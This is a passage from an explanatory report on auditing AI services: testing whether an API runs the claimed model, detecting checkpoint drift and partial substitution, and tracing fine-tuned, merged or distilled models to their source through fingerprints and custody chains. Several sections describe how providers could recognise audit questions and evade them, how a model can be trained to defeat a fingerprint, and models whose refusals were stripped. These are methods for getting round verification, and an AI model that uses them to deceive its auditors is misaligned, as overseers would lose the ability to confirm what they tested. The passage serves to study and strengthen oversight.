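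To find out whether 6 is large, the testers can pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the statistic, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give 6 or more. If the testers conclude that the two models differ whenever the p-value is below 5%, they will be wrong in about 5% of tests where the models are the same, which is the false-alarm rate. The test's power, the share of real differences it detects, depends on the size of the difference and the number of replies.

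In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. It also detected most models fine-tuned for a single round on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

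### Facts, random numbers and likelihoods

Newer tests are designed to identify a model with fewer or simpler questions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model may guess differently each time about very obscure ones. On some questions between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models seldom give. On such questions, four reference models repeated their own earlier answers 84–93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44–79% of the time.

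The tester asks the reference model to propose numerical facts, asks about each one again under varied prompts and settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The tester then measures how often the reference model's answers to these questions are inconsistent, and uses a cautious upper bound on that rate as *p*₀. If the suspect service gives *k* mismatches in *n* answers, the tester calculates the probability of *k* or more mismatches at rate *p*₀, and rejects the service's claimed identity if that probability is below 5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test used 224 questions and the model's answers were inconsistent on 1.3% of them. This gives a *p*₀ of about 4.4%, so a service sold as Sonnet 4.6 would fail with roughly 16 mismatches.

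Across 16 commercial endpoints, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials, 16 with the genuine model and 28 with newer models, but that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. In a field study of six resale platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the model they advertised, and six of those seven advertised a Claude model. Fang and colleagues call KBF "a statistical screening method" and say that finding the cause of an inconsistency requires independent evidence.

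Language models are bad at choosing at random, which provides an even simpler signal of their identity. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour, in four languages. For a typical model and question, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. Bruckner measured the difference between two models' answers and chose the cut-off at which false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common. Both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language, and 10.6% with eight.

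Those rates average over pairs of different models, many of them unrelated, so two checkpoints of Model X would be harder to separate. The answers identified a model's family correctly in 59.5% of cases, against 18.4% by chance, so they provide some evidence of common ancestry but cannot replace a provenance test. Bruckner had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, because the method requires the model's immediate answer.

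If the inspectors have the weights of Model X, they can calculate how probable each returned word is under those weights. Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this for text from services that claim to run an open model. The surprisal *s* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. At each position the weights also determine the average surprisal *H* to expect and its variance σ². The score of a reply is

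*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

summed over its tokens. A reply that the model itself wrote should usually score near zero, while one from another model may contain words that the claimed model finds very unlikely. The testers adjust for the service's sampling temperature and count the replies with *z* above 3. In one setup, the service failed if more than five replies out of 200 were above that line. The highest false-alarm rate on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints was 6.9%.

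### The null hypothesis as a set of permitted configurations

All of these error rates depend on what counts as honest service. In trials by Fang and colleagues, the 2024 equality test raised one false alarm in 16 when it compared a model with itself under the same settings. Across six setups that varied the role prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved text, it raised 29 in 30. These setups changed the distribution of replies but not the weights, and the test's null hypothesis was that the distributions were equal.

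A better null hypothesis covers every configuration the provider is allowed to use. Let *G* be the list of these configurations and *P*(*g*) the distribution of replies from the claimed model in configuration *g*. The composite null hypothesis is that *Q* = *P*(*g*) for some *g* in *G*. The testers test each configuration separately and reject the null hypothesis only if every p-value is below 5%. An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations, and the test against that one gives a p-value below 5% at most 5% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5%, however long the list is. Gao and colleagues used an early version with two configurations, full precision and 16-bit precision.

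In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to coding agents, where the provider often controls the system prompt and the reasoning mode. They listed nine permitted configurations for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, including reasoning on and off, different system prompts and an 8-bit version. When they tested honest services against the default configuration alone, they falsely accused 68.6% of them. Testing the same evidence against all nine configurations lowered the false accusation rate to 1.4%.

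Collecting more data made the single-reference test worse. Across six setups with open models, its false-alarm rate on one group of signals rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the audit was four times as long. A large enough sample reveals any real difference between two distributions, including the difference made by switching off reasoning. Widening the tolerance does not help either, because any tolerance wide enough to accept the honest services would also accept altered copies of the weights. On Lu and colleagues' scale, honest services in three permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered copies, one of them with its refusals removed, were 1.7 to 3.1 units away.

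CertClaim instead gives the service coding tasks through the auditor's own agent software and records details such as how the agent approaches a task and how many calls it makes. It adds separate test questions and accepts the service only if a single permitted configuration can explain all the evidence. In 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and tasks, its false-alarm rate was never clearly above 5%. Its average AUC was 0.992, where AUC is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). None of the six older methods averaged above 0.77. KBF, for instance, flagged the honest model in 67.5% of audits when the model ran in its thinking preset. The six setups in Fang and colleagues' comparison did not include this change. CertClaim still missed some models made by merging the claimed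 weights with those of a close relative.

A longer list of permitted configurations makes a test less likely to flag honest providers, but also less likely to catch dishonest ones. When Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including a version of the equality test, on 16 to 18 legitimate configurations, neither could detect a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Omitting a configuration from the list makes a test more likely to flag providers that use it. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, their own test flagged an endpoint that added an unlisted system prompt.

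The parties to the Model X dispute would have to agree on the list of configurations before anyone runs the test, and the list should depend on the finding. If the finding is about the weights, the list can include every way the developer might run them. If the finding is about the deployed system, the list should include only configurations in which the cyber finding would still hold. Switching off reasoning, for example, doesn't change the weights but could move the cyber score across the threshold.

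Earlier turns in a conversation also affect a model's replies. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over conversations that another had begun, and found that the second model adopted the style of the earlier replies. When a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%. Long conversations also changed the answers of models that had not been swapped. Google's Gemma gave 3 as its "random digit" 94% of the time in new conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. When Tian compared long conversations with new ones, the equality test rejected each of the nine unswapped models in at least 55% of repetitions.

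An agent that spends hours attacking a network produces this kind of long history. To handle it, Tian sends the same history to a trusted copy of the model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the trusted ones by how typical it looks. If the same model wrote them all, the suspect reply is equally likely to take any rank. On two closed models, this method had a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and after four checked replies it detected 81% of the sessions that used a substitute model. The inspectors could prepare by collecting several alternative replies at chosen points in their test transcripts, then resending the same histories later. But Tian collected the trusted and suspect replies at about the same time, so the error rates might be worse after a year of changes to the serving software.

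### Another model or a changed version

Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish between telling two models apart and detecting drift within one. A test for telling models apart should ignore small variations in how a model runs, but a drift test should react to them, because a small variation may be the only visible sign of an update. The developer of Model X says it replaced one checkpoint with another. Two checkpoints from the same training effort can be close enough for a test for telling models apart to treat them as the same model.

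Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average logarithms of these probabilities on two dates. In detecting small changes to five open models, such as light fine-tuning, their method had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the equality test. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, returned the probabilities.

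*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses prompts for which two first words are nearly tied, so that rounding differences can produce either word even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two words stops appearing. If both words were equally likely before, three replies from the unchanged model would still all begin with the same word a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore use five prompts, which reduces the chance of seeing this pattern on all of them by luck to about one in a thousand.

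This method had an average AUC of 0.9 across many kinds of small change, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. In 23 days of monitoring, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. A provider's change log directly confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one.

Neither method can distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different server software. If a drift test finds a change in Model X, the inspectors know only that they should look for the cause. Repeated checks that raise no alarm from the day of the capability test until now are more informative, because even very light fine-tuning often triggers these tests. The inspectors would have to start the checks on that day, because they can't reconstruct a baseline later.

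### When only some replies come from a substitute

A provider might send only 5% of requests, chosen at random, to another model. If inspectors could recognise each substituted reply with certainty, 59 queries would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that none of the 59 replies comes from the other model is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. In practice, a single reply seldom shows which model produced it, so the number of queries needed also depends on how much the two models differ.

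Mei and colleagues measured this with 200 requests to a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, using the provider's default sampling and replies of up to 400 tokens. The table gives the share of audits that detected the substitute.

| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
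| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is closest to the Model X dispute because it concerns an older version that the developer itself serves. The test almost never detected that version. KBF needs the substitute to answer a larger share of requests. In simulations with eight pairs of models, the minimum share for 95% detection with two rounds of questions ranged from 15% to 55% across the pairs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a small pilot that predicts how hard an audit will be, so that testers can set their budget before they query the live service.

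Providers may also divert requests selectively, by topic or customer, as Anthropic does openly with requests that its classifiers flag. If a service diverts only cyber requests, inspectors who ask it fifty-nine questions about history will not detect the diversion. To support a cyber finding, inspectors should sample cyber tasks through accounts like those of the customers they are concerned about.

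### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that can recognise the test questions can answer them with the genuine model and everything else with a substitute. It can also tune a new version to behave like the old one on the questions it expects. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a simple behavioural fingerprint cannot prove a model's identity when a provider can do this. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, the detection rate for a 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15% when the genuine model answered half of the separate test questions.

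Inspectors can make audits harder to recognise by writing new questions for each one, keeping the questions secret, and drawing tasks from ordinary work. A classifier trained on leaked audits recognised nearly all of Lu and colleagues' invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits based on real software issues. The developer of Model X would still have an advantage over a reseller, because it sees all the traffic and can train the model.

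If the developer cooperates beforehand, an auditor can check for a secret signal instead of one that occurs naturally in the model's outputs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, add a hidden statistical pattern to the model's reasoning summaries. Checking this pattern authenticates only the summary, so a different model could have written the answer.

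### How much a match or a mismatch should count

Suppose the inspectors think, before testing, that there is a 10% chance the service is running a substitute. Their test has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 such cases, 100 services would be running a substitute, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 services without one. So if the test flags a service, the probability that it is running a substitute is 90/135, or 67%.

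That calculation assumes that the 5% false-alarm rate holds for this service. With one set of random-number questions, Tian's fixed-reference test flagged a genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations. At that rate, 252 honest services would fail along with the 90 substitutes, and a service that failed would have only a 26% chance of being a substitute. Repeating the test helps if the first alarm was due to chance, but if an unlisted system prompt caused it, the service will probably fail again.

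A mismatch therefore justifies demanding the developer's records, a signed digest or a rerun, but it is not enough to support an accusation that Model X has been replaced. The evidence is stronger if the parties listed the permitted configurations in advance, the reference replies came from the same conversation histories, and tests based on different signals agree. Even then, a mismatch does not measure capability. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a programming benchmark, the distance between the services' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The inspectors should repeat the cyber test on the current service, since a score above the threshold would apply to that service whichever checkpoint it runs.

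How much a match shows depends on which substitute the inspectors suspect. If the test has 90% power, a match lowers the probability of substitution from 10% to 1.2%. If the suspected substitute is the previous release and it answers 5% of requests, the test has 19% power, as the table shows, and a match lowers the probability only to 8.7%. A match is therefore good evidence against a crude swap by a provider that did not recognise the test, but weak evidence that the developer of Model X still serves the exact checkpoint the inspectors tested. To establish that, the inspectors would need a digest tied to the running service.

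## Tracing fine-tuned, merged and distilled models to their source

A finding about Model X may also matter for models that other people made from Model X. Suppose the developer published the weights, and a company in another country now sells a "Model Y" that it says it trained from scratch. The inspectors suspect that Model Y is Model X with some extra training. Comparing digests can't help them, because any extra training would have given Model Y a new digest unrelated to Model X's.

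The inspectors need a provenance test, which estimates whether one model descends from another. It checks for a pattern that survives modification and that independently trained models do not share. Which patterns survive depends on how the company made Model Y. Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models) all start from existing weights and usually keep much of their structure. In distillation, the company trains a student model on the source's outputs. The student can have a different architecture and start from random weights, so it may inherit only the source's behaviour.

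### Comparing weights with SELF

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compare weights from a language model's attention layers, the layers that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Each attention layer has a query matrix *W*q and a key matrix *W*k, which the model multiplies together to get its attention scores. Someone can disguise a copy by multiplying *W*q by an invertible matrix *C* and *W*k by the transposed inverse of *C*, which changes both matrices but leaves the scores the same. They can also shuffle the rows with a permutation matrix *P*, much like the neuron shuffling that defeats a digest.

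SELF uses quantities that neither trick can change. For each layer it computes two products:

*A* = *W*q*W*kᵀ and *B* = *W*qᵀ*W*k.

In a disguised copy, *W*q becomes *PW*q*C* and *W*k becomes *PW*k(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ. The first product is then

(*PW*q*C*)(*C*⁻¹*W*kᵀ*P*ᵀ) = *PAP*ᵀ,

because *C* and its inverse cancel. Shuffling rows and columns does not affect a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space along its main directions. In the second product the shuffles cancel, which leaves *C*ᵀ*B*(*C*ᵀ)⁻¹. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as *B*. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales those vectors whose direction it leaves alone.)

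SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, and scales each list to unit norm. The result is a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

Fine-tuning usually changes these singular values only slightly. If training adds a matrix Δ to *A*, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of Δ. Fine-tuning also tends to alter early layers less than late ones, and to change facts and style more than attention. The limit is loose, however. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. In its third layer, the limit was about 409, but the 256 largest singular values changed by less than 9 on average. The evidence that the fingerprint survives such heavy training is therefore empirical, since the theorem doesn't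 guarantee it.

To set a threshold, they measured models whose ancestry they knew. Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.8 from its base model and CodeLlama was 12.7. The most distant relative, a version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters with no retraining, was at 23.3, and the nearest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was at 34.5. They then tried thresholds from 22 to 33 on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, and chose 24 because it gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%. Because they chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same benchmark, results may be worse on new models, although every threshold from 22 to 26 scored above 99%. The main miss was a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

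A distance below 24 does not come with a probability of error. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) match the weights of two models one pair of matrices at a time and calculate a p-value under the null hypothesis that the models are unrelated. Two states could agree on a threshold for the p-value before anyone runs the test.

SELF also can't show which model came first. Llama-2-7B-Chat and a finance model made from Llama 2 are at distances of 0.82 and 0.85 from the base model, so the distance between them is at most 1.67. SELF would classify them as related, though neither descends from the other. If the cyber finding concerns the final checkpoint of Model X, Model Y would match that checkpoint even if the company started from an earlier base model that never had the final rounds of training.

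### Comparing what happens inside the models

Inspectors with the weights can also run both models and compare their internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compare how models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They average a model's internal state over each kind of request and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction called the refusal vector, which they average over the middle layers. They then compare the two models' vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

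Similarity scores matched all 76 derivatives, drawn from six model families, to the correct base model. These derivatives had been quantized, fine-tuned, merged or fitted with adapters. Heavier changes lowered the scores more. A pruned derivative of Llama-3.1-8B scored only about 0.3 against its siblings, and a distilled one mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Two models with their refusals removed scored about 0.5 against their source. Unrelated models stayed below 0.1, so inspectors could still have recognised all of these models, but with less room for error. That smaller margin is a weakness for dangerous-capability findings, because people who want to misuse a model often start by removing its refusals.

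In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how the internal state changes as it passes through a model. For each layer and each of 200 secret prompts, they record the size of the layer's change relative to the state it received, the difference between that figure and the previous layer's, and the state's total distance from its starting point. They standardise these numbers and compare them between models at matching depths. They count two models as related if the similarity is 0.5 or more.

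The researchers compared 14 source models with a pool of 56 models from seven families. All 98 related pairs had a similarity of at least 0.5, and none of the 672 unrelated pairs did. Even a Llama 2 derivative with 700 billion tokens of extra training scored above 0.99, while merged models scored about 0.8. The prompts have to stay secret because an attacker who knows them can train a model to evade the test. When the researchers trained a model this way, its similarity to the source fell almost to −1 on the prompts used for that training but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker had not seen.

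An older method, REEF, compares the internal states themselves, and at the same cut-off it classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. These errors are partly statistical, since even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 on REEF's similarity measure with 200 prompts and states of 8,192 numbers. A standard correction lowered that score to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

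Yet Xu and Sheng report 100% accuracy for REEF. In their comparison, the true base model only had to score higher than the other candidates, which it can do even if all the scores are high. The inspectors of Model Y have a harder problem, since the company may be telling the truth and none of the candidates may be the source. A method's accuracy at picking the closest candidate is weak evidence of how well it would recognize that none of them is the source.

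### Comparing outputs

If the company sells Model Y only through an API, the inspectors can examine only its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) borrow an idea from the study of manuscripts, where copies that share unusual variants probably share an ancestor. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and look for those the source model answers wrongly but confidently, choosing the same option whatever order the options come in. They drop questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and keep the best 40.

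The tester asks the suspect model each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's choice. In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much narrower, at 32 to 21.

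Across 770 pairs from 56 public models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while four older output-only methods detected 7–19%. The older methods did badly partly because the test often compared a base model with a chat model. When every model got plain text without chat formatting, the best older method detected 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for Stemma.

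Building the fingerprint requires the probabilities that the source model gives to each option, so someone with access to Model X's weights would have to do it. The researchers did not test Stemma against a company that tries to evade it. The questions come from a public benchmark, so such a company could retrain its model to answer that benchmark differently. The researchers advise against attributing a model to a source based on the score alone.

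A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high if the inspectors don't know which source to suspect. If they compare Model Y with 50 unrelated models and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore test all the candidates together and return a set of possible sources:

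1. Send the same prompts to the suspect and every candidate, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's.
2. Find the candidate that is closest relative to the others.
3. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates at random. Repeat this many times and count how often a candidate stands out as much as the real one did.
4. If that happens in 5% of the shuffles or fewer, move the closest candidate into the set and go back to step 2 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

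With enough prompts, the set should contain every true source on the list with at least 95% probability. In trials with two true sources among 50 candidates, the set contained both sources 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. Those trials used 100,000 short prompts and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The guarantee covers missed sources but doesn't limit how many models are wrongly included in the set. A candidate can stand out because it comes from the same family as the true source, and Qiu and colleagues found that this happened more often with longer candidate lists when there was at most one true source. The set also can't include a model that nobody put on the list. An empty set is some evidence for the company's account, provided the inspectors used enough prompts to detect a true source.

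### Detecting distillation

Weight tests can miss distillation completely. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama-2-7B and was also trained on the output probabilities of OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. Its SELF distance from Llama-2-7B is 0.44, but its distances from the other two are 56.5 and 44.6, well into the range of unrelated models. The name "distilled" can also mislead. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on answers from R1. SELF places them within 5 of the original Qwen and Llama models but can't identify R1 as the source of the answers.

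A developer can prepare for this by training the model to produce a signal that student models will learn. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called PROSE. The developer chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and writes a secret list of sentence structures for the conclusions of answers. Each structure specifies how the parts of the meaning relate, such as how a calculation leads to its result, but leaves the wording free. The developer then fine-tunes the model on answers that follow these structures, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data to confine the pattern to the chosen subject.

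To check a suspect, the developer asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that match a secret structure. Models without the fingerprint occasionally match by chance, at a rate that the researchers put at no more than 2.95%. They set the threshold for *n* = 100 questions with a standard inequality:

100 × 0.0295 + √((*n*/2) ln(1/0.001)) ≈ 21.5,

rounded up to 22. If the answers are independent and the 2.95% limit holds, a model without the fingerprint would reach this count less than once in a thousand tests.

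The researchers then trained students on 1,000 answers from a fingerprinted 3-billion-parameter model. When 50 of the questions in the training data (5%) were mathematics questions, the student matched on 57 of 100 test questions. With larger shares of mathematics questions, the number of matches levelled off at around 90. Five other planted fingerprints failed at every share. Most of them rely on a model having learned secret replies to secret prompts, and a student that never sees the prompts has little chance to learn the replies.

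When the training data contained no mathematics, the student did not carry a detectable PROSE fingerprint either. Where the developer puts the fingerprint therefore matters. A company that wants Model X's hacking skills would mostly ask it about hacking, so a fingerprint in mathematics might never reach the student. The developer also has to plant the fingerprint before release, because it can't add one to copies that other people already hold. It should publish a salted commitment to the secret structures at the same time, since otherwise it could write the list of structures later to fit whichever model it wants to accuse. Even a genuine match shows only that the student was trained on text with the fingerprint, which might have come from someone else's dataset.

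### The Pangu dispute

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to argue from a similarity score. On June 30, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), accusing Huawei of "upcycling" the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

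One way to compare two models is to take the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at every layer. This gives four curves across the depth of each model, which are rescaled and correlated with the other model's curves. Between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models in the comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in known derivatives, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one.

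zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reported a second piece of evidence: Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that it had not built the model by further training another company's, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright line, which is evidence about code and not about weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder reported, though archived copies remain.

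The statistic has serious weaknesses as proof. It reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number, so each comparison rests on a few dozen points. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly without any common cause. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values against a true correlation of zero, but unrelated language models commonly score 0.3 to 0.7, so a low p-value does not rule out independent training. The comparison group has only twelve models, and correlations within the Qwen family alone run from 0.4 to 0.9. If models can reach 0.9 because their makers used similar methods, 0.927 is not far outside the normal range.

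The score was a good reason to look more closely, especially because it was high for all four matrices. Neither the score nor Huawei's denial establishes whether Huawei used Alibaba's weights. Since both companies have published their weights, anyone can apply a test that matches the weights themselves and has a known error rate. Huawei could also show early checkpoints and training logs, which should exist if it trained the model from scratch.

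### What descent leaves open

Suppose the inspectors do establish that Model Y descends from Model X, which exceeded the cyber threshold. They still don't know whether Model Y exceeds it. SELF works because its fingerprint barely reacts to changes that can transform what a model does, as four of its own test cases show:

| Derivative | Distance from source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit version | 0.004 | Lower numerical precision |
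| Qwen2.5-7B, "abliterated" version | 0.63 | Someone removed the refusals |
| Llama-2-7B after an attempt to forge its fingerprint | 6.1 | Lost the ability to predict ordinary text |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.0 | Extensive further training on code |

All four are below the cut-off of 24, so SELF correctly identifies them as derivatives. But the damaged Llama would fail almost any capability test, while Qwen2.5-Coder may well beat its source at programming. A shorter distance also doesn't mean a smaller change in behaviour. The abliterated model and the ordinary instruction-tuned version are both 0.6330 from the base, even though the abliterated model is meant to answer harmful requests that the instruction-tuned version refuses.

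The safest course is to run the cyber test on Model Y itself. If there are hundreds of derivatives, or the company refuses access, the agreement needs a rule about what to presume in the meantime. A reasonable rule would treat a fine-tuned or lightly compressed derivative of Model X as above the threshold until its maker shows otherwise, because the derivative started with the capability and its maker is best placed to test whether it was lost. This presumption is harder to justify for a heavily pruned model or a small student, which may have kept only some of Model X's capabilities. If Model X had been below the threshold, its derivatives should not be presumed to be below it too, since further training could have taken any of them above it.

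## Custody of the tested model and the burden of proof

A digest is of little use if nobody can produce the file it came from. If the developer of Model X has deleted the tested checkpoint, the inspectors can't repeat their test or compare the checkpoint with Model Y. If a copy survives, each side may accuse the other of altering it. A tested model therefore needs a chain of custody like the one criminal courts use for blood samples and weapons, which records who held the evidence at each moment to show that nobody altered it.

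### From selection to disposal

Suppose an agreement lets the inspectors test Model X in the developer's own data centre. The table tracks the checkpoint from the first day of the visit to its destruction years later.

| Step | What the two sides do | What the home state can say if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The inspectors pick a checkpoint from the developer's signed list and compare it with the live service | The developer never released that version |
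| Hashing | Each side computes the digest with its own software, and both sign it | The digest belongs to some other file |
| Sealing | They encrypt a reference copy, seal the drive and make a working copy for the test | The inspectors altered the weights before the test |
| Testing | The test machine hashes the working copy as it loads, while both sides watch | The machine ran a different model |
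| Logging | Both sides sign every entry, including failed runs and any human help | The inspectors left out runs, or helped the model |
| Storage | A custodian keeps the drive, and both sides check it on fixed dates | The stored copy is not the one they sealed |
| Re-testing | Both sides attend the opening, check the digest and repeat the old test before trying a new one | The test changed, so the scores do not compare |
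| Disposal | Both sides confirm in writing that no dispute is open, then destroy the copy | The inspectors destroyed evidence that would have cleared the developer |

Both sides compute the digest because either could cheat if it did so alone. The developer could hash one file and load another, and the inspectors could hash a file they had already altered. Since the reference copy stays encrypted, they should also record a digest of the encrypted file so that the custodian can check that the copy is intact without decrypting it.

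A broken seal matters less for model weights than for a blood sample, because if the file still matches the signed digest, nobody has changed the weights. But a broken seal may mean that someone has copied them.

Each log entry should include the digest of the previous entry, so that removing one invalidates every later entry. Each side can take a copy of the latest digest home at the end of the day. However, a log cannot make up for testing the wrong checkpoint. If the inspectors spend two weeks on one that the developer never meant to release, even a flawless log will only confirm the home state's objection that the findings concern the wrong model.

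### What government evaluators record today

Government evaluators do not yet publish anything this complete. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, comes closest when it tests open models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explains that it downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided the developers' APIs, which it warned might give different results, especially on safeguards. It chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users.

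CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, as CAISI (2026) had done with one test for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Matching published scores is a good way to detect a faulty installation but a poor way to confirm which model was tested. Both times CAISI used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, each give or take about two points, so scores on that test can't distinguish the three models.

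Giving a date with a model's name helps identify which version was tested. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 as separate models. In CAISI's later comparison on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, R1 scored 16.7% and R1-0528 scored 35.5%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave the name, developer and release date.

The GLM-5.2 report includes neither a hash of the model files nor the Hugging Face commit they came from, although CAISI had the files and could have hashed them quickly. The report, dated July 8, 2026, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the change. The weights may well have been identical and the test setup slightly different, but a reader can't confirm that from the name "GLM-5.2"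 alone.

Verifying which version of Kimi K3 that joint assessment tested is a harder problem. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, but the two institutes published their results on July 23. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Anyone who downloads the weights would have to take Moonshot's word that they match the version the institutes tested. Moonshot could have given the institutes a digest of the weights on the day of the test, for anyone to compare with the published files later.

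CAISI tested closed American models through cloud APIs, with the developers' filters switched off for the capability tests. It depended on the providers to run the versions they named. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly depends on developers. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* identifies the model by name and by Anthropic's announcement date, April 7. The model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

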